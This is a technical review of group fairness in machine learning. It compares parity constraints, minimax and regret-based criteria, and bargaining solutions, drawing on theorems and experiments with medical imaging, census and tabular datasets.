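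Following the signal satisfies demographic parity here without losing accuracy, because half of each group has a positive signal. It is also the minimax choice, since no other rule does better for group b. If the model could use group membership, it could satisfy equalized odds by adding errors to its predictions for group a until both groups had an error of 20 percent. This would be levelling down, but much less harmful than ignoring the signal. Blum and Stangl's theorem avoids the problem because it allows the model to use group membership and assumes that the target model is equally accurate for both groups.

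### Which constraint recovers the target model

In the first four rows of the table, the target model accepts the same share of each group and is equally accurate for both, the model can use group membership, and data are unlimited.

| Bias in the training data | What recovers the target model | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Group b's positives and negatives are missing at the same rate | Unconstrained training, equal opportunity, equalized odds or demographic parity | People are missing at random |
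| Group b's positives and negatives are missing at different rates | Equal opportunity or equalized odds; demographic parity only if the developer has the inputs and groups of the full population | The acceptance and rejection conditions, or Theorem 7 for parity |
| The records list some of group b's positives as negative | Equal opportunity or demographic parity, but not equalized odds | 1 − 2η > 2rν(1 − η), with flips unrelated to the inputs |
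| Group b has wrong labels, and its positives and negatives are missing at different rates | Equal opportunity; demographic parity only if the developer has the inputs and groups of the full population | The acceptance and rejection conditions, or Theorem 7 for parity |
| Groups appear in the wrong proportions | Risk parity or minimax training | The target model has equal group risks, and every model's group risks are the same in training and target data |
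| Groups appear in the wrong proportions among people with the same label | Equalized odds | The target model satisfies equalized odds, and each label's overall share is correct |
| An adversary replaces a share α of the records | No method can guarantee recovery; demographic parity with random predictions limits the average loss of accuracy best | The model can use group membership, and some available model satisfies parity on clean data |

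## What experiments show

The theorems on repairing biased data assume unlimited data and an algorithm that always finds the best model under the constraint. Real training has neither, and most experiments have found that parity constraints make predictions worse for some or all groups. The exceptions depend on the kind of bias in the data and on how well the inputs predict group membership.

### Chest X-rays

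In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) compared methods that equalise performance between groups with methods that target the worst-served group. They used 376,206 images from Boston (the MIMIC-CXR dataset) and 222,792 from Stanford (CheXpert). Separate models predicted whether a scan showed a fracture, a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) or no abnormality (labelled "No Finding"). They defined groups by sex, by race and ethnicity, or by four age bands.

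They tested three simple baselines and seven methods designed for fairness:

- **Baselines.** These were ordinary training, balanced training (which repeats images from smaller groups until all groups are equally large) and a separate model for each group.
- **Equalized-odds methods.** One uses an adversary that tries to predict the group from the scores of patients with the same label. Two penalise differences between the groups' scores, and another builds equalized odds into the optimisation as a constraint.
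- **Worst-case methods.** GroupDRO gives more weight to groups with high loss as training proceeds. ARL and Just Train Twice ignore group membership and give more weight to examples that the model gets wrong.

The test set was a random sixth of the images, so it resembled the training data. One of the main measures was each group's AUC, the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Zhang and colleagues also measured cross-entropy, true and false positive rates, and calibration, or how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies.

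No method significantly outperformed balanced training for the worst-served group on any measure. Balanced training sometimes beat ordinary training, especially on AUC. Balanced sampling had also produced most of the improvement in worst-group accuracy in Martinez and colleagues' MIMIC-III experiment.

The equalized-odds methods hardly closed the gaps at first, because Zhang and colleagues had chosen each method's settings by worst-group AUC, which favoured weak penalties. When they increased the penalty step by step for three of the methods, strong penalties equalised true and false positive rates between ethnic groups but helped no group. Whenever a group's true positive rate rose, its false positive rate rose too. By the time the model satisfied equalized odds, AUC had fallen sharply and calibration had become much worse.

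This experiment did not test demographic parity, which would have caused many errors on these data. In MIMIC-CXR, 63 percent of the images from patients aged 18 to 40 have the No Finding label, compared with 23 percent of those from patients over 80. By Zhao and Gordon's bound, a model with equal positive rates for these two age bands would have an error rate of at least 20 percent in at least one of them.

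### Why every group can lose

Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, already found a similar pattern in health records. They trained models for 25 combinations of database, clinical outcome and sensitive attribute, using fairness penalties of varying strength. The penalties were based on criteria including demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. Penalising differences between the groups' predictions worsened several measures of performance within nearly every group.

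Their version of demographic parity requires the whole distribution of predicted risks to be the same in every group, which is stricter than requiring equal rates of positive decisions. Suppose a hospital follows up everyone with a predicted risk above 10 percent. Equal follow-up rates require only that the same share of each group is above 10 percent. The stricter version also rules out one group having more predictions of 2 percent and fewer of 8 percent than another, although that difference doesn't affect who gets followed up. The results may therefore overstate the harm from requiring equal decision rates at a single threshold.

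Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found the same effect in models trained on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. They defined groups by the dataset's "Male" label and penalized violations of equal opportunity. As the penalty reduced the gap in true positive rates, accuracy fell overall and in the worst-served group.

To explain this, they split a model's error into three parts. Noise is disagreement between labels for the same input. Bias, in the statistical sense, is error from a model too simple to fit the data. Variance is error caused by generalising from a limited sample. In simple models of tabular data, noise and bias usually make up most of the error, and both appear as errors on the training data. A constraint can then shift errors from one group to another.

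A large image network can fit nearly every training label. Its true positive rate on the training data is then close to 100 percent in both groups, so it already satisfies equal opportunity there and the constraint has nothing to correct. The gap appears on new images, where it depends mainly on the difference in variance:

gap in error on new data ≈ |V_a − V_b|

A penalty calculated on the training data doesn't measure this difference. It can still reduce the gap by disrupting training, because random or constant predictions satisfy equal opportunity.

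Zietlow and colleagues set demographic parity aside, and their explanation doesn't apply to it in the same way. A network that fits every training label gives positive predictions at each group's base rate, so if the base rates differ, it violates demographic parity even on the training data. A parity penalty can reduce this violation, but only by introducing errors.

Their own method used a generative network, which edits photographs, to give the model more varied examples from groups with low accuracy on held-out images. It was the only method they tested that improved performance for the disadvantaged groups.

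*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) traces levelling down to maximising accuracy subject to equality. It allows for exceptions, including models that are not expressive enough to treat groups differently. The lending example about changes of address, where parity lowered the worst-group error, fits that description.

A broader benchmark, *MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022), compared eleven algorithms on ten medical imaging datasets. Here too, the leading fairness methods did not significantly improve fairness over ordinary training, whether or not the test data came from the same distribution as the training data. The rule for choosing the final model did have a significant effect. *FairMedFM* (2024) is a similar benchmark of 20 foundation models (large pretrained models that developers adapt to particular tasks), with 17 datasets and six methods for reducing unfairness.

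### Fair representations with and without injected bias

Jones and colleagues tested when fair representations help and how they perform on data like the training data. They used two datasets of chest X-rays, two of skin images and one of retinal images. They paired each dataset with its available attributes, such as sex, age, race or skin type, which gave eleven combinations, each with two groups. The task was always to detect disease.

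For each combination, they kept the original data and made three biased versions. Each biased version altered half of the diseased members of one group and left the other group unchanged. They compared ordinary training with an adversarial method that aims at demographic parity and a class-conditional method that aims at equalized odds. They trained each method on each version from five random starts, for a total of 660 runs.

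When trained and tested on the original data, the adversarial method was either less accurate than ordinary training or about as accurate for both groups in all eleven combinations. It reduced accuracy most where the group was hardest to tell from the images.

If the original data are unbiased, as Jones and colleagues assumed, Proposition 4.8 doesn't predict that damage, because the adversary should have nothing to remove. They suggest that when separability is low, features that reveal the group may be entangled with features that reveal the disease, so removing one removes the other. They also gave the adversary the same weight on every dataset, and a lower weight might have done less damage where there was little group information to remove.

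For the biased versions, they trained on the altered data and tested on the original data. The results depended on the type of bias:

| Injected difference | Change to half of one group's diseased patients | Result compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Images made less sharp | Higher accuracy for the altered group where separability was high |
| Prevalence | Patients removed from the data | Little benefit |
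| Annotation | Patients relabelled as healthy | Little benefit |

Fair representations brought no improvement at low separability under any type of bias. When Jones and colleagues combined the three types, they found a statistically significant association between separability and the difference in accuracy. At high separability, accuracy rose for the altered group and held steady for the other, while at low separability it fell substantially for both. They plotted the size of these differences but did not give numbers in the text. The class-conditional method showed the same trends.

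The artificial difference in presentation may have been unusually easy to correct. The blur appeared only in images of diseased patients from one group, so an ordinary model could learn to treat blur as a sign of disease and then miss the disease in that group's sharp test images. But blur also revealed the group, so adversarial training to remove group information also discouraged the model from using this misleading cue. A real difference in presentation, such as later diagnosis in one group, may be much harder to separate from the disease itself.

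The annotation result is less encouraging than the result in Blum and Stangl's model of bias, where demographic parity can correct this much label bias if the labels are otherwise accurate and the groups have equal base rates.

Base rates clearly differ between groups in some of the medical datasets. In MIMIC-CXR, about half of the images from patients under 60 are labeled No Finding, compared with about 30 percent of those from older patients, based on figures from Zhang and colleagues. The adversarial method also differs from the theorem's. It removes information from the representation, whereas the theorem's method adjusts decision thresholds and keeps the order of patients within each group.

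The experiment removed diseased patients, a form of under-representation that demographic parity generally can't correct from the biased sample alone. Equalized odds can correct it under Blum and Stangl's assumptions, but the class-conditional method followed the same trends as the adversarial one. The experiment therefore doesn't confirm the theoretical advantage of equalized odds, although the class-conditional method only approximates equalized odds and the assumptions may not hold.

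### Label errors and under-representation

A method may improve on ordinary training because ordinary training did badly. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker had measured how much biased labels harm ordinary training in the label-bias test described earlier, where they relabelled 25 percent of one group's diseased patients as healthy. They compared ten models trained on the altered labels with ten trained on the original ones, using the same eleven combinations and no fairness method.

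As separability rose, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy, while the other group was mostly unaffected. Jones and Glocker report one exception in the Boston X-rays, where separability by sex was highest and mislabelling women also significantly lowered accuracy for men. They suggest that the model learned separate rules for the two sexes and so had fewer useful examples for men.

A fairness method therefore has more damage to repair when separability is high than when it is low. At low separability, removing group information also risks removing signs of disease.

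Ceccon and colleagues found a similar pattern beyond medical images. They studied five tabular datasets and two medical image datasets, using models without a fairness constraint. They removed members of the disadvantaged group from the training data or relabelled some of the group's positive examples as negative, then tested on unaltered data. They also measured how well the other inputs predict the group. They call this proxy strength, and it corresponds to group separability.

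The table gives the gap in true positive rates between the groups, in percentage points, averaged over ten runs. The tabular models are logistic regressions. In each dataset, Ceccon and colleagues used the more desirable outcome as the positive label, such as access to medical attention or a prediction of no reoffending.

| Dataset and attribute | Proxy strength (AUC) | Unaltered data | Group absent from training | 20% of positives relabelled | All positives relabelled |
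|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH chest X-rays, sex | 0.998 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.989 | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
| Crime, ethnicity | 0.985 | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 |
| Adult, sex | 0.935 | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, skin type | 0.895 | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |
| German Credit, age | 0.794 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.694 | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Folktables, race | 0.682 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

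Leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data significantly widened the gap in only two cases, sex in Adult and sex in the chest X-rays. This could be because much the same rule works for both groups in the other datasets. Representation could still matter when groups need different rules.

Label bias did more damage. Relabelling 20 percent of the disadvantaged group's positives as negatives significantly widened the gap in four of the eight cases, all with a proxy strength of at least 0.89. Relabelling all of them widened it by 19 to 47 points in the five cases with the strongest proxies, but by only 4 points in the Folktables employment dataset.

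The evidence is fairly weak that leaving a group out can be better than including it with slightly biased labels. With 20 percent of the positives relabelled, leaving the group out narrowed the gap in six of the eight cases, but the improvement was larger than its standard deviation only for marital status in Adult.

A small gap between groups can also hide a loss for everybody. In the chest X-rays, wrong labels lowered the disadvantaged group's true positive rate but hardly affected the other group's. In Folktables, they lowered the rate in both groups, so the gap grew only slightly. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker had warned that group fairness metrics may be inappropriate when separability is low. A developer who tracks only the gap could miss the loss, which would show up in the worst-served group's performance when measured against correct labels.

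Ceccon and colleagues found that label bias also greatly widened the gap in positive prediction rates, which an auditor can measure without correct labels. But the gap is only a warning sign, because a real difference in base rates can also produce it.

When Ceccon and colleagues dropped the input most closely related to marital status in the Adult dataset, a strong proxy, the gaps in true positive rates and positive prediction rates fell sharply. In Folktables, where proxies are weak, dropping the input most closely related to race made hardly any difference.

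### Penalties and the Pareto front

Some of the harm from parity methods may come from how they enforce fairness. In *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026) trained logistic regressions to minimise average loss plus a fairness penalty. They used three samples of US census data on employment, with men and women as the groups, and varied the strength of the penalty. In all three samples, the models moved well away from the Pareto front.

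The penalty in this test was for individual fairness, which means treating similar people similarly, so the result doesn't directly measure how much a demographic parity penalty worsens performance. But any penalty that isn't a function of the group risks can move a model off the Pareto front in the same way.

Tanji and colleagues propose to search only among models on the front. For each set of group weights μ, they train the model h_μ that minimises the weighted average of the group risks. They then choose the weights that give the best value of the fairness metric:

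minimise, over μ, Fair(h_μ), where h_μ minimises Σ_a μ_a R_a(h)

If Fair is the largest group risk, this becomes the minimax problem. If Fair measures the demographic parity gap, the method searches the front for the model closest to parity.

They tested the parity version on four regression datasets, including students' grades and the severity of Parkinson's disease, with ten random splits of each. The table compares its average results with those of minimax training:

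| Method | Parity violation on test data | Prediction error on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Closest to parity on the front | 0.867 | 2.555 |
| Minimax | 1.073 | 2.531 |

The search reduced the parity violation by about 19 percent compared with minimax training, while prediction error rose by about 1 percent. So even among models on the front, the one closest to parity and the minimax model can differ. The error figures are averaged over everyone, so they don't show how much performance fell for the worst-off group. The datasets also measure outcomes on different scales, so an average across them is only a rough guide.

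Most of the parity violation remained. Where the front shrinks to the utopia point, the search can't reduce the violation at all, because only one set of predictions is available.

### Which criterion and which test labels

People often cite experiments on equalized odds in arguments about parity metrics in general, so it matters which criterion each experiment tested. The table covers the experiments in this section in which researchers trained models to meet a fairness criterion, except the broad benchmarks.

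| Study | Criterion | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah | A family that includes demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds | Similar to the training data |
| Zhang and colleagues | Equalized odds; worst-case performance | Random part of the same data |
| Zietlow and colleagues | Equal opportunity and equalized odds | Held-out images from the same data |
| Jones and colleagues | Demographic parity; equalized odds | Original data, with or without bias added to the training data |
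| Tanji and colleagues | Individual fairness as a penalty; several metrics, including demographic parity, on the Pareto front | Random part of the same data |

There is therefore less direct evidence on demographic parity than one might expect from the number of negative results. It comes mainly from the experiments on health records and fair representations, and from the earlier experiments by Zhao and Gordon and by Lei and colleagues. None of these experiments used a model that generates text, so they offer little guidance on language models.

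None of the test sets is known to be unbiased either. Jones and colleagues only assumed that their original medical datasets were unbiased. Ceccon and colleagues say that their "unbiased" test sets are just random samples of the original data, so the COMPAS test labels still depend on who was arrested, as they did in Maity and colleagues' experiment.

Zhang and colleagues checked how reliable such labels are. In MIMIC-CXR, a rule-based program derives the labels from radiologists' written reports. The team asked a radiologist to read 1,200 reports that the program had labelled No Finding, and the radiologist agreed with only 64.1 percent of the labels. Agreement didn't differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, but it was lowest for patients over 80 and highest for those aged 18 to 40.

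The models also performed worst for the oldest patients, so part of the models' apparent error may come from incorrect labels. Jones and colleagues treated MIMIC-CXR, among other datasets, as unbiased. Their comparison still shows what happens when a developer adds a known bias and then removes it, but not how a method would perform against correct diagnoses.

For 42,877 images taken during hospital stays, Zhang and colleagues also compared the predictions with in-hospital death and length of stay, which don't depend on the written reports. Calibration against the No Finding labels didn't differ significantly between groups, but calibration against length of stay differed between age groups and was worse for patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "Other". They could not tell whether the age differences came from biased labels or from differences in care.

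An unbiased dataset can be too small to train a model but large enough to test one. Ceccon and colleagues recommend using scarce, carefully labelled data from disadvantaged groups first for evaluation.

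## Weaknesses of worst-group risk as a target

Several of these experiments are evidence against parity constraints because the constraints did not help the worst-served group. But worst-group risk can also be criticized as a target, even when the labels are trustworthy.

### When one group is hard to predict

Suppose a developer has to choose between two models:

| Model | Risk of group a | Risk of group b |
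|---|---|---|
| Model S | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Model T | 0.39 | 0.30 |

The largest group risk is 0.40 under Model S and 0.39 under Model T, so Model T is the minimax choice. Compared with Model S, it lowers group a's risk by 0.01 but raises group b's by 0.25. The Pareto condition that Martinez and colleagues add to minimax fairness doesn't prevent this choice, because each model is better than the other for one group, so both are Pareto optimal.

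Group a has this much influence because its outcomes are hard to predict. Its risk is about 0.40 under either model, so harm to group b doesn't raise the worst-group risk until group b's risk exceeds that level. The bank that couldn't tell its two groups apart had the same problem. Its minimax prediction suited the group with less predictable repayments and gave the other group twice its lowest possible risk.

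One reply is to keep the target but allow a worst-group risk somewhat above the minimum. Diana and colleagues note that a small increase in the worst group's error can greatly reduce overall error, which is a reason to use the capped version of their algorithm. A cap of 0.40 lets the developer use Model S, which has an average risk of 0.225 if the groups are equally large, compared with 0.345 for Model T. But the algorithm minimises the average under the cap, so a small group still gets little protection. If group b makes up less than about 4 percent of the population, Model T has the lower average and the algorithm selects it again.

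### Minimax regret

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose minimising a different quantity. A group's regret is its risk minus the lowest risk that any available model could give it:

Regret_a(h) = R_a(h) − min_h′ R_a(h′)

Minimax regret means choosing the model whose largest group regret is as small as possible. In the example, the lowest available risks are 0.39 for group a and 0.05 for group b:

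- **Model S:** 0.40 − 0.39 = 0.01 for group a, and 0.05 − 0.05 = 0 for group b.
- **Model T:** 0.39 − 0.39 = 0 for group a, and 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25 for group b.

The largest regret is 0.01 under Model S and 0.25 under Model T, so the developer chooses Model S. The bank would move its prediction from 0.60 to 0.75, where both groups have a regret of 0.045.

Agarwal and Zhang give an example about estimating an average under squared error. One population always produces the value 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability, for an average of 0.5. The only available estimates are 0.3 and 0.6. Noise adds 0.25 to the second population's risk whichever estimate is used. The estimate 0.3 has a risk of 0.04 in the first population and 0.29 in the second, while the risks for 0.6 are 0.25 and 0.26. The minimax choice is therefore 0.6, which is far from the first population's true value.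 Minimax regret gives 0.3, whose largest regret is 0.03, compared with 0.21 for 0.6.

They also describe a case where minimax regret does worse. Three models have the following risks, with 0.51 standing for any number slightly above 0.5:

| Model | Risk, population 1 | Risk, population 2 | Largest risk | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| f₂ | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
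| f₃ | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Minimax regret leads to f₂, which lowers population 1's risk by 0.01 but raises population 2's by 0.5. The minimax choice, f₃, is arguably the right one. Both criteria depend only on the worst figure, so either can lead to a large loss elsewhere for a tiny gain.

Regret also doesn't account for how high a group's risk is to begin with. If the lowest possible risks for two groups are 0.39 and 0.05, a model with risks of 0.44 and 0.05 has the same largest regret as one with risks of 0.39 and 0.10. A defender of minimax fairness can reasonably object that the first model adds risk to the group that already has more. If group a's lowest possible risk is high only because the institution collects poor information about that group, using regret treats a fixable disadvantage as unavoidable.

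### Fairness as bargaining

Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, treat the groups as parties negotiating over one shared model. A group's utility is the negative of its risk. If the groups fail to agree, they all get a baseline predictor h₀, such as one that makes the same prediction for everyone. Each group's ideal outcome is the model with the lowest risk for its own members.

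They propose to measure what share of its possible improvement each group receives:

ρ_a(h) = [R_a(h₀) − R_a(h)] / [R_a(h₀) − min_h′ R_a(h′)]

The developer then chooses the model whose smallest relative improvement is as large as possible. If the baseline risk is 0.5 in both groups, the most that group a can gain is 0.11, and the most that group b can gain is 0.45:

- **Model S:** 0.10/0.11 = 91 percent for group a, and 0.45/0.45 = 100 percent for group b.
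- **Model T:** 0.11/0.11 = 100 percent for group a, and 0.20/0.45 = 44 percent for group b.

Model S is again the choice. Han and colleagues show that this criterion and several others correspond to classical solutions in bargaining theory. The table applies each criterion to the two models.

| What the developer optimises | Bargaining solution | Model S | Model T | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
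| Lowest worst-group risk | Rawlsian | 0.40 | 0.39 | T |
| Highest minimum reduction from the baseline risk | Egalitarian | 0.10 | 0.11 | T |
| Lowest worst-group regret | Equal loss | 0.01 | 0.25 | S |
| Highest minimum relative improvement | Kalai–Smorodinsky | 91% | 44% | S |
| Highest product of the groups' reductions | Nash | 0.045 | 0.022 | S |

The egalitarian solution agrees with minimax fairness here because the groups have the same baseline risk.

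Bargaining theorists compare these solutions by the axioms they satisfy. The four that matter most here are Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and individual monotonicity. Symmetry means that swapping the groups' names doesn't affect the outcome. Scale invariance means that multiplying one group's risks by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't affect the choice. Individual monotonicity means that if new models become available, but the baseline and one group's best possible risk stay the same, the other group doesn't end up worse off.

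With two groups, only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies all four axioms. The Nash solution fails only individual monotonicity, because adding models to the set can leave a group worse off. The egalitarian and equal-loss solutions satisfy symmetry but not scale invariance, and they guarantee only a weak form of Pareto optimality, which rules out a model only if another is better for every group. But under the egalitarian solution, adding models never hurts any group. With more than two groups, no solution satisfies all four axioms, and Han and colleagues use a weaker version of individual monotonicity.

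Label noise shows why scale invariance might matter. Suppose a random fifth of one group's labels are wrong. A model with a true error rate of r in that group then has a measured error rate of 0.2 + 0.6r. The group's regrets shrink by 40 percent, so minimax regret gives it less priority. The noise doesn't change the group's relative improvement. Minimax fairness gives the group more priority, because the noise raises its measured risk whenever r is below one half.

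Maximizing the smallest relative improvement also guarantees that no group does worse than under the baseline, provided the baseline is one of the available models. The baseline has a relative improvement of zero in every group, so the best model's smallest improvement can't be negative. Minimax regret can leave a group worse off than under the baseline.

Han and colleagues illustrate this with 2018 census data from North Dakota. They predicted the incomes of white and non-white full-time workers from age alone, with the average income as the baseline. Knowing a worker's age could reduce the prediction error about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. Under minimax regret, non-white workers got 82 percent of their possible improvement and white workers got −74 percent, meaning that predictions for white workers were worse than if the model had ignored age. Under relative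 improvement, both groups got 57 percent.

These percentages are shares of very different amounts. If white workers' possible improvement is one unit, non-white workers' is about ten. When the target switches from minimax regret to relative improvement, white workers gain about 1.3 units and non-white workers lose about 2.5. Whether the switch is fairer depends on whether a group has a claim to an amount of accuracy or to a share of what is possible for it.

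The direction can also reverse, as in Hawaii, where age was far more informative about white workers' incomes and minimax regret gave non-white workers 24 percent of their possible improvement and white workers 78 percent. Across 400 combinations of state, grouping and input, possible improvement differed between the two groups by more than a factor of two in 26 percent of cases. These models used a single input. With four inputs, the ratio between the two racial groups rose from 0.10 to 0.32 in North Dakota and was 1.14 in California.

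The result also depends on the baseline. If group a's baseline risk in the two-model example were 0.405 instead of 0.5, Model S would achieve only 0.005/0.015, or 33 percent, of group a's possible improvement. This is less than the 44 percent that Model T achieves for group b, so the choice would switch to Model T. Han and colleagues accept this dependence and recommend a simple baseline that the developer fixes in advance. They don't claim that relative improvement is always best, and suggest choosing a criterion based on which axioms matter in the application.

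### When ordinary training is already minimax fair

All these disagreements disappear if one model is best for every group, since every criterion in the table then leads to it. In that case, minimax training may have nothing to add. Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023), in *When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?*, prove that ordinary training gives each group its lowest available training risk under two conditions:

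- **Recoverable groups.** Some function in the model class identifies each person's group from the inputs.
- **An expressive class.** For any available functions f, g and h, the combination h(x)f(x) + (1 − h(x))g(x) is also available. If h(x) is 1 for members of one group and 0 for everyone else, this applies f to that group and g to the rest.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose ordinary training produced a model that was not the best available for group a. The developer could use group a's best model for its members and keep the original for everyone else. This combination is also an available model, by the two conditions, and it has a lower average risk. But ordinary training finds the available model with the lowest average risk, so it can't have produced the original.

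This resembles Lemma 4.3 of the minimax Pareto framework, but it concerns risks on the training data and doesn't require unlimited data. A weaker version covers groups that are partly recoverable. If an available function can identify 60 percent of a group's members without including anyone outside the group, ordinary training performs as well on those members as the group's own best model does. The theorem gives no guarantee for the other 40 percent.

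Singh and colleagues tested the theorem on 36 combinations of tabular dataset and grouping, using five types of model that took the group as an input. They treated a difference of less than one percentage point in worst-group accuracy as negligible. For all five types, statistical tests on held-out data supported the claim that ordinary training was no more than one point worse than minimax training.

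But the tests did not show that the two methods were equivalent. Some minimax models did much worse than ordinary ones, especially neural networks, for which the minimax algorithm has no convergence guarantee. Ordinary training may therefore have matched what the algorithm found without reaching the true minimax optimum. To allow for this, Singh and colleagues also compared ordinary training with separate models for each group, and again found that ordinary training was no more than one point worse. On cross-entropy, they couldn't rule out that ordinary training was worse than minimax training for logistic regression or decision trees.

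The theorem guarantees less when data are scarce. A large network that fits every training label is minimax fair on the training data but can make many errors on new members of a small group. Singh and colleagues also note that the expressiveness condition is hard to check for a given class of models.

The theorem doesn't apply when the groups can't be identified from the inputs, as with the bank's identical files. Singh and colleagues observe that the original minimax experiments showed large differences only where the groups were defined partly by the labels, as in the intensive care records.

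Ordinary training often meets the minimax standard. This is a reason to try ordinary training first, but it doesn't count against the standard, because an auditor still has to measure each group's risk to find out whether the standard was met. This objection and the one about hard-to-predict groups also apply in different situations. A group can force a compromise that makes predictions worse for others only if the groups need different predictions and the model can't provide them.

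### Which groups count

A minimax model protects only the groups that someone has named. Suppose a model is wrong about 10 percent of young men and older women, but 30 percent of older men and young women, and all four combinations are equally common. Its error is 20 percent for men, for women, for younger people and for older people. Another model has an error of 22 percent in all four combinations. The first model is the minimax choice if the named groups are the two sexes and the two age bands. Naming the four combinations instead makes the second model the minimax choice, because its worst-group error is 22 percent and the first model's is 30.

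Something similar can happen with real data. *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018) compared an algorithm that enforced fairness for each attribute separately with one that also covered subgroups. On three of four datasets, the first algorithm did much worse on subgroup fairness.

Naming smaller groups makes worst-group risk harder to measure. Diana and colleagues prove that the gap between a group's error on the sample and its true error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of group members in the sample. The smallest group therefore limits how far a developer can trust the measured worst-group error. If 20 groups of 25 people all have a true error rate of 20 percent, the highest measured error rate among them will be about 36 percent on average. A minimax search could then shift weight to that group because of chance.

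A partial remedy is to collect more data from small groups. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) distinguishes the weight a decision maker places on a group's errors from the amount of data available about that group. A developer can therefore oversample a group to learn more about it without giving its errors more weight when choosing a model.

The groups that a developer cares about may also be the wrong ones to use in training. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) studied this with several datasets, including chest X-rays in which the task was to detect fluid around the lungs. The researchers arranged the training images so that the presence of a pacemaker matched the presence of fluid in 95 percent of images for one sex and 80 percent for the other. In the test images, the two were unrelated.

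On data like the training images, a model that relied only on pacemakers would correctly diagnose 95 percent of one sex and 80 percent of the other. A developer who saw this gap might run minimax training with the sexes as groups. But the misleading pattern would remain, because pacemakers and fluid would match in at least 80 percent of the data however the sexes were weighted. Giving equal weight to the four combinations of pacemaker and diagnosis reduces the match to 50 percent, as in the test images.

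Alloula and colleagues tested four methods, including a minimax one, on four datasets. They found that training with some groupings gave much better results than ordinary training, while training with others gave worse results. They conclude that a gap between certain groups isn't enough reason to train on those groups. A developer can still judge the finished model by its risk for each sex while training on other groups.

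### Ranking the groups below the worst

With three or more groups, several models can have the same worst-group risk. Suppose one model has group risks of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10, and another has 0.40, 0.20 and 0.15. Both can be Pareto optimal, and minimax fairness doesn't distinguish between them. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) extends minimax fairness by selecting the minimax models with the lowest second-highest risk, then among those the ones with the lowest third-highest risk, and so on. This rule favours the second model.

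The exact rule is unstable, however. Suppose one model has error rates of 0.50, 0.50 and 0 in three groups, another has 0.52, 0 and 0.50, and the developer may choose between them at random for each prediction. Only the first model minimises the worst error, so the exact solution has a third-highest error of zero. If the developer slightly overestimates the lowest possible worst error, at 0.51, an even mixture of the two models becomes acceptable, with errors of 0.51, 0.25 and 0.25. An estimation mistake of 0.01 thus raises the third-highest error from zero to 0.25. The paper defines an approximate version that tolerates such mistakes and gives algorithms for finding models that satisfy it.

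This refinement doesn't solve the problem of the hard-to-predict group. It still ranks Model T above Model S, because the other groups' risks count only after the worst group's risk has been minimized.

### Groups nobody has named

Some methods try to protect groups without requiring a list of them. Martinez, Bertran and colleagues (2021), in *Blind Pareto Fairness and Subgroup Robustness*, minimise the risk of the worst possible subgroup that makes up at least a share ρ of the population. For any model, that subgroup consists of the people with the highest losses. The developer specifies only ρ. The method adds the Pareto condition so that it doesn't needlessly harm everyone else.

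If ρ is too small, the method becomes useless. With two possible labels and either the Brier score or cross-entropy, Martinez and colleagues prove that the only solution is to predict 50 percent for everybody when ρ is at or below a critical size:

ρ* = 2 E[ min_y p(y | X) ]

The expectation in this formula is the lowest achievable error rate, so the critical size is twice that rate. Suppose 85 of 100 applicants with identical files will repay. A subgroup of 30 could contain all 15 defaulters and 15 of the repayers, and no prediction for that subgroup could be more than 50 percent accurate. The method allows such subgroups because membership can depend on outcomes as well as inputs.

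The critical size was about 30 percent for the Adult income data. The table gives the method's accuracy there for four ethnic groups:

| Group | Share of the data | Accuracy, ρ = 15% | Accuracy, ρ = 25% | Accuracy, ρ = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 85.6% | 62.3% | 65.0% | 80.2% |
| Black | 9.6% | 67.5% | 69.7% | 88.0% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 2.9% | 62.0% | 64.1% | 79.1% |
| Other | 1.8% | 65.5% | 68.5% | 86.9% |

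Protecting smaller unnamed subgroups made predictions worse for every ethnic group. Even at 15 percent, the guarantee doesn't cover the three minorities, because each is smaller than that. Covering them would require a ρ far below the critical size.

One way to avoid this is to consider only groups that the inputs define, such as patients over 70 at a particular clinic. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) studies how to learn one predictor that does nearly as well on every such group as the best model for that group. The groups may overlap, and there may be infinitely many. This target resembles low regret for every group, so a group with noisy outcomes doesn't determine the result. It is achievable because the best prediction for a given input is best for every group that contains people with that input. The predictor may need to be more complex than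 the models it is compared with.

For each group g and comparison model h, the predictor Q must satisfy:

E[ g(X) (ℓ(Q(X), Y) − ℓ(h(X), Y)) ] ≤ ε

Here g(X) is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. The data required grows roughly as (d_G + d_H)/ε², where d_G and d_H measure the complexity of the sets of groups and models. Okoroafor proves that, under mild conditions, no method can work with substantially less data.

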